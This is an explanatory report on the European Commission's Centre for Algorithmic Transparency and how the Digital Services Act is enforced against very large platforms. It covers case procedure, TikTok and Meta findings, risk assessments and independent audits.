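# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and its role in enforcing the Digital Services Act

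## What ECAT is and whose powers it uses

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the European Commission whose staff study and test the algorithms behind the largest online services in the EU. It is part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and has its main office in Seville. The Commission launched it in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. The DSA sets rules on how online services deal with illegal content, users' complaints, advertising and the wider risks those services create for society.

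The Commission can open cases, demand documents and fine companies, and DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy, runs the investigations. ECAT can do none of this itself, so what it can achieve depends on the Commission's powers, which companies they cover, and how far Commission officials rely on ECAT's work.

### Which services the Commission supervises

Some DSA duties bind online services of almost any size. The heaviest apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Companies normally report their own numbers, though the Commission calculated Pornhub's itself. The Commission then designates the service as very large, and the extra duties begin four months later. The company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, such as harm to minors or to elections. It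 must also pay for a yearly independent audit and, on request, give regulators access to data and explain its algorithms.

The Commission made its first 19 designations on 25 April 2023, the month it launched ECAT. Its list of 6 November 2026 has 28 services, 25 platforms and three search engines. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a pornographic site whose audience it estimated at below 45 million.

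One of the three search engines is an AI chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, the same day as Reddit and Roblox, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No other chatbot has its own designation. The Commission has been investigating Grok, the chatbot on X, since January 2026, but under X's designation.

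Article 56 of the DSA splits supervision of these companies between the Commission and the member states. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties for very large services, which are in Section 5 of the DSA's third chapter. The Commission and the country where the company has its main EU establishment can both enforce the duties that these services share with smaller ones, but the country loses its powers once the Commission opens a case on the same infringement. Each country acts through a Digital Services Coordinator, its national DSA authority. Ireland's is the coordinator for 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, so without the Commission's exclusive power, a single national regulator would have had to police the systemic risks of most of the large platforms in Europe.

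### ECAT's staff and work

The Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022) reported that the Commission planned to base ECAT at the JRC site in Seville, with further staff in Brussels and in Ispra, Italy. At the launch, BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* described a team of data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers. ECAT's head of unit is Alberto Pena Fernández.

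The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), the unit's web page, has no figures for ECAT's staff or budget. Under Article 43 of the *Digital Services Act*, designated companies pay an annual fee meant to cover the Commission's estimated costs of supervision, but the Commission does not say there whether any of that money funds ECAT.

On the same page the European Commission divides the unit's work into three lines:

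- **Platform assessments and investigations.** Staff inspect algorithmic systems to support enforcement, run technical tests to learn how those systems function, and advise on secure ways of giving regulators and researchers access to data.
- **Scientific research and foresight.** They study the social effects of algorithms over the short and long term, and look for ways to identify and measure systemic risks and the measures companies take against them. They also develop methods for making algorithms fair, transparent and accountable, with most attention to search and to recommender systems, the algorithms that select and rank what each user sees.
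- **Networking and community building.** They bring together outside specialists on algorithmic transparency, and act as a hub for research that uses data obtained under the DSA.

Only the first line of work contributes directly to cases. It is also the least visible to the public, probably because Article 84 binds Commission staff and the experts they appoint to professional secrecy about what they learn from companies.

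### A unit without an article

ECAT has no legal personality or powers of its own under the DSA. Articles 56 to 93, which cover enforcement from the division of powers to court review, do not mention it in the Council of the EU's final text. This is unsurprising, since the Commission was still setting up the unit in December 2022, after the law was adopted.

The closest thing to a legal basis for ECAT is Article 64, which requires the Commission to "develop Union expertise and capabilities" with the national coordinators and their joint Board, where appropriate by borrowing staff from member states. The Commission must also coordinate the assessment of systemic and emerging issues at very large services, and it may ask other EU bodies for help. Recital 137, part of the law's explanatory preamble, justifies this on the grounds that breaches by such services may be especially complex to identify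 and address. It also allows the Commission to draw on "centres of excellence", a phrase that fits ECAT well enough, though the recital names no specific body.

The Commission has a duty to build expertise but can choose how to do it. It could rename ECAT, merge it into DG CONNECT or close it without any change to the DSA's articles on enforcement. According to a JRC leaflet, ECAT contributes expertise to a supervisory role that belongs exclusively to the Commission.

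In practice ECAT supplies analysis, DG CONNECT builds and runs the case, and the Commission takes the decision. A company can appeal against that decision, but not against the ECAT test results used to support it. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell who did the work, because in press releases the Commission presents findings as its own whether they came from ECAT, DG CONNECT's own staff, a national regulator or a contractor.

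### How a case runs

Most cases start with a request for information. The Commission may send one before it opens formal proceedings, either as a simple request or as a formal decision. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for giving false or misleading answers, or for not replying to a request made by formal decision. Many requests lead to no further action that is publicly known. Amazon received three between November 2023 and July 2024, and by November 2026 the Commission had not opened proceedings against it.

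If the Commission suspects a breach, it may open formal proceedings. It notifies the company and every Digital Services Coordinator, and the national authorities then lose their power to pursue the same conduct. If users face a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order temporary measures while it investigates.

The Commission next issues preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view that the company has broken the DSA and the remedies it is considering. The company may examine the case file, and the Commission must give it at least 14 days to reply in writing. Meanwhile, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national coordinators. Each member state has one vote, and the Commission chairs the Board without voting. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's views, but the Board has no veto.

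The company can offer commitments at any point during the proceedings. If the Commission thinks they would secure compliance, it can make them binding and drop that part of the case. Otherwise it either closes the investigation, having found no breach, or adopts a non-compliance decision. If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission can then fine it up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding year. The Commission must weigh the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach when setting the amount.

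A company fined for breaching the extra duties for very large services must also draw up an action plan, which has to include an independent audit of how the company carries it out. The Commission decides whether the plan is good enough after hearing the Board. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and Temu's in October. A company that still does not comply faces penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

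The enforcement articles contain no deadline for finishing an investigation, only a limitation period of five years for penalties, which restarts with each investigative step up to a general maximum of ten. The pace has varied a great deal:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | Commitments on part of the case, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
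| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 |
| Meta, reporting and appeals | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |

The case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, is the exception. The Commission threatened interim measures on the day it opened the case, and TikTok suspended the reward feature within days.

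### Meta's commitments

The most recent case in the table is an example of a settlement. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions. Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them binding and gave Meta four months to put them in place (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

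Users will reach Meta's reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). They will pick from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts that urge people to consult a lawyer before reporting. People appealing against a moderation decision will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. The Brussels Times also reported that the Commission issued two closing decisions in the same proceedings, concluding that the conditions for continuing its investigation were not met.

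Meta paid no fine, and Article 71, on commitments, does not require the Commission to establish a breach first. That looks lenient after a 31-month process that was partly about counting clicks, but users will get the new forms by spring 2027 without waiting for litigation over a fine. If Meta breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case and can also fine the company up to 6% of turnover for breaking them.

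The case also has limited bearing on ECAT because reporting tools and appeals fall under the ordinary duties that smaller platforms share. The Commission needs people who can analyse algorithms most when it enforces the separate systemic obligations.

Other parts of the proceedings opened in April 2024 continue, and one of them advanced three days later. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission alleged failures in Meta's risk assessment and safeguards for scam advertising, which do fall under the systemic obligations. The Commission listed as evidence public material from outside sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, and unspecified "internal responses". It did not mention ECAT. ECAT's staff may still have worked on the case, but the announcement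 doesn't show whether they did.

### Is ECAT independent enough?

ECAT is part of the Commission, a political executive, and is not independent of it. The Commission's members are mostly career politicians nominated by national governments. They have to consider trade and foreign policy as well as the DSA, and they have some discretion over whether to open a case. The DSA's enforcement articles use the word "independent" for the Board and for the outside experts and auditors whom the Commission may appoint to help monitor a company, but not for the Commission's own analysts.

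Analysts might feel pressure to find the breach their superiors want, or their superiors might suppress a politically awkward finding.

Companies have decent protection against an invented breach. The Commission may base a decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer, and the company has a right of access to the file. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. Large platforms can afford engineers and lawyers to expose the flaws in a weak test.

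However, in the text from the Council of the EU, Article 79(4) excludes the Commission's internal documents from the company's access, and an ECAT memo could well count as one. The Commission may disclose ECAT's results if it needs them to prove its case, and it would then have to disclose at least enough for the company to respond. But if a memo cast doubt on the case and the Commission treated it as internal, the company would have no right under that article to see it.

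Suppressed findings are the harder problem. If ECAT found something alarming and the Commission chose not to act, there would be no case, and so no file for the company to read or fine for a court to review. The company would also have little reason to complain. A national coordinator that suspects a systemic breach can formally ask the Commission to assess it, and outside researchers can publish their own research, but neither would necessarily know what ECAT had found.

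The argument for keeping the expertise in-house is mainly practical. Thierry Breton, then Internal Market Commissioner, said around the launch that the DSA supplied the legal tools to open the "black box" of platform algorithms and that ECAT's expertise would be "crucial" to using them, BayFOR reported. Investigators who do not understand a ranking system will ask for the wrong data and may not notice when the answer is incomplete. Analysts who work alongside them can help draft the request, read the reply and suggest a follow-up question within days. A separate agency would need its own access to confidential material and procedures for sharing it, and the Commission it advised would still take the decisions. ECAT already has a little distance from DG CONNECT because it sits in the JRC.

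The benefits of ECAT's closeness to the Commission seem to outweigh the drawbacks in cases the Commission brings, because the company has every reason to expose bad analysis. When the Commission does not bring a case, publishing more of ECAT's work would help more than moving ECAT elsewhere. ECAT could, for example, publish its test methods and, once a case has closed, its results with trade secrets removed.

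## Checking a platform's risk assessment and safeguards (Articles 34 and 35)

Supervision of a very large service starts with the company's own risk assessment. Article 34 of the DSA requires the company to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of its service, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. The Commission must judge whether the company did both properly.

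### What a company must assess

Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or dangerous products
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, privacy and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

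The company must consider how its algorithms (including recommender systems), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and use of data influence these risks. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages.

Article 34 requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. TikTok, for example, combines the two into a rating of inherent risk, then accounts for its safeguards to give a lower rating of residual risk.

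The European Board for Digital Services (2026) distinguishes risk from actual harm in its second yearly report on systemic risks. A company must act if the risk exists, so the Commission does not have to prove that a video feed made a particular person ill.

Companies must carry out a risk assessment at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The Commission relied on the pre-launch requirement in the TikTok Lite case, where it suspected that TikTok had launched its reward programme without first assessing whether it was addictive.

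The company sends its reports to the Commission and the national coordinator, and later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. Officials can therefore ask for the analysis behind a rating, which outside critics usually can't see.

### What a company must do about the risks

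Under Article 35, safeguards must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and must fit the specific risks the company has found. The article gives examples:

- changing the design or features of the service
- testing and adapting algorithms, including recommender systems
- speeding up or improving content moderation
- changing how the company selects and shows advertisements
- adding age checks and parental controls
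- labelling deepfakes

A company can choose among these measures or do something else, but it must pay particular attention to the effect on fundamental rights. For instance, TikTok could reduce exposure to distressing videos by deleting everything about depression, but that would also silence people describing their own illness or looking for support. Reducing how often such videos appear is easier to justify as proportionate.

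Recital 90 adds that companies should use the best available scientific evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

### Four questions for TikTok's 2025 report

The DSA has no checklist for reviewing a risk assessment, but the wording of the two articles suggests four questions, in this order:

1. Does the company tie the risk to a specific design feature?
2. What evidence supports its ratings of severity and probability?
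3. Does the safeguard act on that risk?
4. Do the company's figures show that the safeguard works, or only that people use it?

TikTok's 2025 report is a good one to try them on because the Commission has since challenged how TikTok handled one of the risks in it, the "rabbit hole" effect, in which someone who lingers on a few videos about dieting soon gets a feed full of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the relevant parts of the report.

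TikTok does fairly well on the first question. It calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that recommendations based on a user's interests and past behaviour can narrow what that user sees. It also accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video complies with its rules. But when TikTok rates the risk, it ties it less closely to the algorithm. It puts concentrated content in a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. For adults, it says the risks may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which makes it sound as if users cause the problem.

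TikTok rated that whole category "Medium-High" for severity and "Likely" for probability, which gave an inherent risk of "Medium-High" and a residual risk of "Medium". A single score for several different problems is a poor measure of any of them, since a dangerous challenge might be rare but deadly, while long sessions are common and often harmless.

Isola found limited information on what TikTok shows people after the first video: how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether the sequence keeps people watching longer. TikTok should be able to work out much of this from its own logs. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) also found limited information behind TikTok's "Medium" residual rating for fundamental rights, because TikTok did not publish the underlying assessment. The Commission has objected to thin evidence before. In its preliminary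 findings against Temu in July 2025, it said the marketplace had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own site.

On the third question, TikTok's main safeguard at least addresses the right problem. Its "dispersion" models are meant to prevent runs of similar videos on themes that TikTok permits but considers potentially harmful when seen in large amounts. However, TikTok does not disclose how many similar videos the models allow in a row, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

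The evidence for the "Medium" residual rating is even weaker. TikTok relies partly on figures for videos it removed under its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos it leaves up. Even if TikTok removed every video that breaks its rules, it could still show someone fifty permitted videos about loneliness in one evening.

TikTok also gives users tools to change their feeds and, as Isola notes, measures these tools by adoption. High adoption could be a bad sign if people keep pressing a button because it does not work. Comparing users who have a safeguard with similar users who do not would be much more informative.

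According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users without changes aimed at preventing repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. The experiment raises ethical questions, but it also suggests that TikTok could have offered regulators better evidence than removal figures.

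The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared TikTok's and Meta's EU risk assessments with internal documents disclosed in American lawsuits. It found significant gaps between how the companies described their safeguards and how well those safeguards worked.

### The Commission's findings on the "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA over the rabbit hole effect. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers both the risk assessment and the safeguards. Martin reported that officials told journalists TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly.

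Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". TikTok would have no reason to remove any single video, so the case is about how it ranks them. The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design experts helped them review about 20,000 videos.

They concluded that TikTok's safeguards do not work well enough. Dispersion leaves too much repetition, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission says the button stops working because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

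The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the biggest change, because many people watch without liking, commenting or searching, and TikTok would have much less information for choosing their next video. But viewing time is a poor guide to what people want, since someone may watch a distressing video to the end and still wish they had not seen it.

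TikTok rejected the findings and said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that "distort our platform's architecture", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok did not specify in the quoted statement which claims it considers inaccurate, though it can now examine the Commission's file and answer in detail.

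Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute. The Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and the press accounts contain no figure for how often similar videos recurred. The finding on risk assessment looks solid because Isola's criticisms concern what TikTok itself wrote. The finding that the safeguards are ineffective depends more on test results that only the Commission and TikTok can see.

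ECAT's part in the case is also unknown. Neither the Commission's short announcement nor Martin's account mentions it. The experts in system design could have come from ECAT, DG CONNECT or outside the Commission.

The TikTok investigation has already influenced policy. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals, such as viewing time, to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the case had directly inspired this provision.

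### Addictive design and scam advertising

The Commission had already challenged other parts of TikTok's design in February 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission objected to these features because they keep people on the app, whatever they are watching. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and had ignored signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night.

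The Commission also criticised TikTok's safeguards. It found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said parental controls required extra time and skill from parents, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. It suggested disabling infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. In July 2026 it also made preliminary findings on addictive design against Meta, and it is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

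TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company argued that there is no scientific consensus on the effects of screen time and quoted a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence of direct harm to children's mental health.

This is a reasonable objection to treating long hours as harmful in themselves. But a company must still investigate whether some people use its app compulsively, because Article 34 covers foreseeable risks as well as proven harm. The objection is also weaker in the rabbit hole case, where the Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to particular themes. TikTok has accepted in its own report that this exposure may harm people.

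The scam-advertising findings of 3 December 2026 against Meta involve much less scientific uncertainty, since nobody disputes that losing money to a fake investment scheme is harmful. The European Commission said that millions of deceptive advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. In its preliminary view, Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was, or studied tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated advertisements in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment.

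Meta identified the risk of scam advertising in its first four annual assessments for Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed largely unchanged. A weak safeguard can look plausible in a single report, but a risk that barely changes over four years is good evidence that the safeguards are not working, or at best are only keeping pace with the scammers. In either case, a company that took the annual assessments seriously would have tried different safeguards.

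The Commission said Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools for reporting them. Its suggested remedies included verifying advertisers' identities, training human reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks. These are more conventional than a redesigned feed, and it should be easier to tell whether they work.

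None of these findings appears to have become a final decision by early December 2026. Bot Mutiny still described the February findings against TikTok as preliminary on 9 November, and the scam-advertising findings were only days old.

### ECAT's research and the Board's yearly report

ECAT's documented contribution to this stage of supervision is mostly research, and much of its recent work concerns young people. In November 2025 it held a workshop in Seville with around 100 researchers on the risks platforms pose to children's mental and physical health. It selected 14 of 52 submissions, on subjects such as sleep, how to categorise harms, and how to follow the same users over a long period.

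The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Major platforms, minor users* (2026) reports that experts called for stronger moderation, age verification and more openness about design. Many also wanted better access to platform data. Such access is particularly important for risk assessment because researchers cannot easily separate a recommender system's effect from its users' preferences unless they know what the system showed those users.

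A more practical tool followed in July 2026, when the JRC released the Online Minors Protection Matrix. According to the European Commission, it links common features of online services to the children's rights they affect, the opportunities and risks they create, and examples of safeguards. It is meant for developers, service providers and auditors. ECAT's news page that year described new publications that help platforms identify risks and safeguards, and the matrix fits this description.

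The matrix should help with the first of the four questions because it starts from features. A company using it would find it harder to write about "online engagement" in general without discussing autoplay or recommendations. But the matrix cannot show how much harm a feature causes on a particular service, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used it in a case.

Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, to publish a yearly report identifying the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. The first edition came out in November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026. The second draws on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, independent research and evidence from civil society groups.

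The Board found that risks to minors were among the most prominent and recurrent. It warned that recommender systems designed to maximise engagement may encourage compulsive use and amplify content that harms minors' mental health. It did not name best practices, although the law asks for them, but said it would aim to do so in future editions as it gains experience. It also said that companies should not treat the report as guidance on how to comply.

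The Board had some reason to be careful, because a company under investigation could cite an official report's praise for a safeguard in its defence. But a list of risks and safeguards that the companies have mostly described already is of limited use to a company that wants to know whether its own safeguards are good enough. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first edition, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and use more outside research.

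### Should there be a measurable threshold?

The Commission complains that TikTok's measures do not "sufficiently reduce" how often similar content appears. It has not said publicly how much reduction would be sufficient, and the DSA sets no threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the DSA has no single definition of systemic risk, unlike the EU's AI Act and financial stability rules. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) adds that the law does not specify how to carry out an assessment or which indicators can credibly show that a service infringes people's rights.

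This is a serious problem for companies, which face large fines but cannot check in advance whether they meet the standard. It is also a problem for the public, because a company can choose a method that makes it look good, and nobody can compare a "Medium" rating from TikTok with one from Meta.

The argument for a flexible standard is that a single numerical limit would work badly. A marketplace poses different risks from a search engine, and those risks change as companies add features. Companies could also game a fixed limit. If the law allowed no more than three similar videos in a row, TikTok could comply by inserting an unrelated clip after every third one. The harm also depends on the viewer, since a run of cooking videos might be fine for most people but bad for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

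In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said that risk assessments "clearly lead to improvements" and that it can use its enforcement powers when a company's assessment is not diligent or its safeguards are not effective. But Meta's scam risk stayed largely unchanged for four years, which is a fairly strong counterexample, at least to the idea that the assessments lead to improvements on their own.

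The law sets no limit on repetition, and probably shouldn't, but the case for specifying what companies must measure is much stronger. For example, large video platforms could all report how many of the next hundred recommendations are on the same sensitive theme after a user watches a few videos on it. They could report this with and without the safeguard, and separately for minors and adults. Regulators could then compare services and see whether a safeguard was improving, without declaring one number safe for everybody.

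The Commission could already do this under Article 35, which lets it issue guidelines on specific risks in cooperation with the national coordinators, as it did for elections in 2024. It also uses its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark when it enforces Article 28, a separate duty that covers platforms of almost any size. ECAT would be an obvious choice to design the measurements, since it already studies how to identify and measure systemic risks. Guidelines would not bind the companies, but a company that preferred its own measure would have to explain why it was better.

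## Reading the independent audit (Article 37)

After a company has assessed its own risks, an outside auditor checks its work. Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to commission an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each of the company's duties under the DSA's third chapter, from reporting forms and advertising to systemic risk, and on any DSA codes of conduct the company has signed.

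### The rules for auditors and companies

The company chooses its auditor, within limits. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for the audit. For example, a company should avoid hiring a firm that has advised it on DSA compliance or moderated its content, but it can hire the firm that audits its accounts. An auditor that lacks expertise in algorithms can subcontract that part of the work.

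For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks. A single negative conclusion, even over one faulty procedure, makes the overall opinion negative.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and say how else it will address any breach.

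Under Article 42, the company sends both reports to the Commission and its national coordinator without undue delay. It must publish them, along with its risk assessment, within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information first. The first 19 services came under these duties in late August 2023, so their reports usually appear in late November. ChatGPT's auditor will have until about January 2028 to finish its first report.

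### How an auditor tests an algorithm

The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance".

Before the audit starts, the company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of how its algorithms interact. For each duty, the auditor then estimates how likely the company is to break the rule, how likely the company's own checks are to let a false statement through, and how likely the auditor is to miss that statement too. The higher these risks are, the more evidence the auditor needs. The regulation calls the first one, the risk of non-compliance, "inherent risk", while TikTok uses the same term when it rates risks to users.

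An auditor examining TikTok's dispersion models, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos, would start with the internal controls. It would check whether anyone at TikTok monitors how often the models fail and whether that monitoring is reliable. Next, it would study the system itself through design documents, logs and interviews with engineers. The auditor would have to test the algorithm only if it still had reasonable doubts or thought a test necessary for some other reason.

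The auditor could do this in a simulated environment, collect data from the live app, or try to reproduce TikTok's own accuracy figures. Its samples must account for personalisation and, where relevant, groups such as minors. For safeguards under Article 35, it must also compare how the company handled the risk before and after introducing them.

TikTok's published report lacked a before-and-after comparison. But an auditor who is satisfied with the controls and the paperwork can stop before testing the feed. A team including Branislav Pecher and Ivan Srba (2026) compared selected audit reports on duties involving algorithms. They found inconsistent approaches and outcomes, and no advanced methods for testing complex algorithms.

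If evidence is missing, the auditor does not have to give a negative conclusion. It must explain why it could not reach reasonable assurance, and in practice it issues a "disclaimer" or says it is "unable to conclude". A company with poor records could therefore avoid a negative conclusion on the duty in question, although the auditor must separately judge whether the company cooperated with the audit.

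### Results of the three rounds

The third round is still coming out, so there is no full count yet. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some companies had not published their reports by 1 December 2026. They also report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, and FTI rejected its argument that verification would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

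KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the best count of audit opinions from the second round, published in late 2025. Of 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. KPMG audits some of the platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits look, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

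The results for individual duties were much better. Auditors gave negative conclusions on 6% of them, down from 11% in the first round. The table shows the share of services with a negative conclusion on some of these duties, and approximate numbers calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people the decision on content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% (9 services) |
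| Telling users the outcome of a complaint (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% (5) |
| Extra transparency reporting by platforms (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% (5) |
| Reporting on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% (5) |
| Avoiding manipulative design (Article 25(1)) | 26% | 5% (1) |
| Explaining recommender systems and offering one without profiling (Articles 27 and 38) | 13–25% | 0 |

Auditors were toughest on duties where they could check whether a notice went out on time or a report contained the right figures. They were more cautious about safeguards against systemic risk under Article 35(1), where 30% of services received a positive conclusion, 43% a positive conclusion with comments and 9% a negative one. Auditors reached no conclusion on 17%.

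The clean result on recommender systems also does not show that the feeds are harmless. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and any options for changing them, which it could do even if its feed were harmful.

The overall opinions are hard to compare. KPMG found that X received no negative conclusion on any duty, but X's auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. The audit that Google (2025) published for Google Play adds its own grades, such as "negative – except for", which covers partial compliance.

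*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. Only X, audited by FTI, received negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 in that round. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers, and most other services passed, often with comments. Albert found that the auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. Google Search's auditor, for instance, recommended a clearer policy on when the company must assess risky features before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

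### TikTok's audit and the Commission's findings

According to the EFF, a digital rights group, KPMG issued TikTok's disclaimer and said it could not assess compliance with the systemic risk duties because two Commission investigations were pending. One of them, opened in February 2024, led to the rabbit hole findings in November 2026.

In the second round, auditors again reached no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 for several social media platforms. KPMG's analysis does not name the platforms, but TikTok was probably one of them, since it kept the same auditor and the February 2024 case was still open.

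KPMG's first audit therefore neither supports nor contradicts the Commission on rabbit holes. Even if KPMG had given TikTok a positive conclusion, the Commission could have found a breach without either of them making a mistake.

For one thing, KPMG and the Commission looked at different periods. KPMG's first audit covered part of the year that began in late August 2023, and the Commission published its findings more than two years after that year ended. TikTok could have changed its algorithm several times in between.

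The auditor and the Commission would also have used different benchmarks. An auditor bases its criteria on the company's own benchmarks, although it can criticise them. If TikTok's benchmark were that dispersion models must be in place and regularly updated, TikTok could pass easily. The Commission asked whether the models reduced repetition enough, which is a much harder test.

The evidence would probably have differed too. KPMG could have worked with psychologists to review thousands of videos, as the Commission did, because TikTok has to give its auditor access to data, staff and test environments. But the rules did not require a review on that scale, and TikTok would have had to pay for it.

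### What the Commission can take from an audit

The Commission can trust an audit most on matters of record, such as whether the company finished its risk assessment on time, who approved it and whether the supporting documents exist. During FTI's first audit of X, for example, X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but failed to produce it for the auditor, according to Albert. An investigator would know to ask for that document first.

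The annexes may be even more useful, because they must include the documentation and results of any tests the auditor ran on the company's algorithms. The Commission receives the confidential version, so its analysts could repeat a test or run it on a different group of users. The reports can also reveal the benchmarks the company set for itself. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes the first round of audits but counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures.

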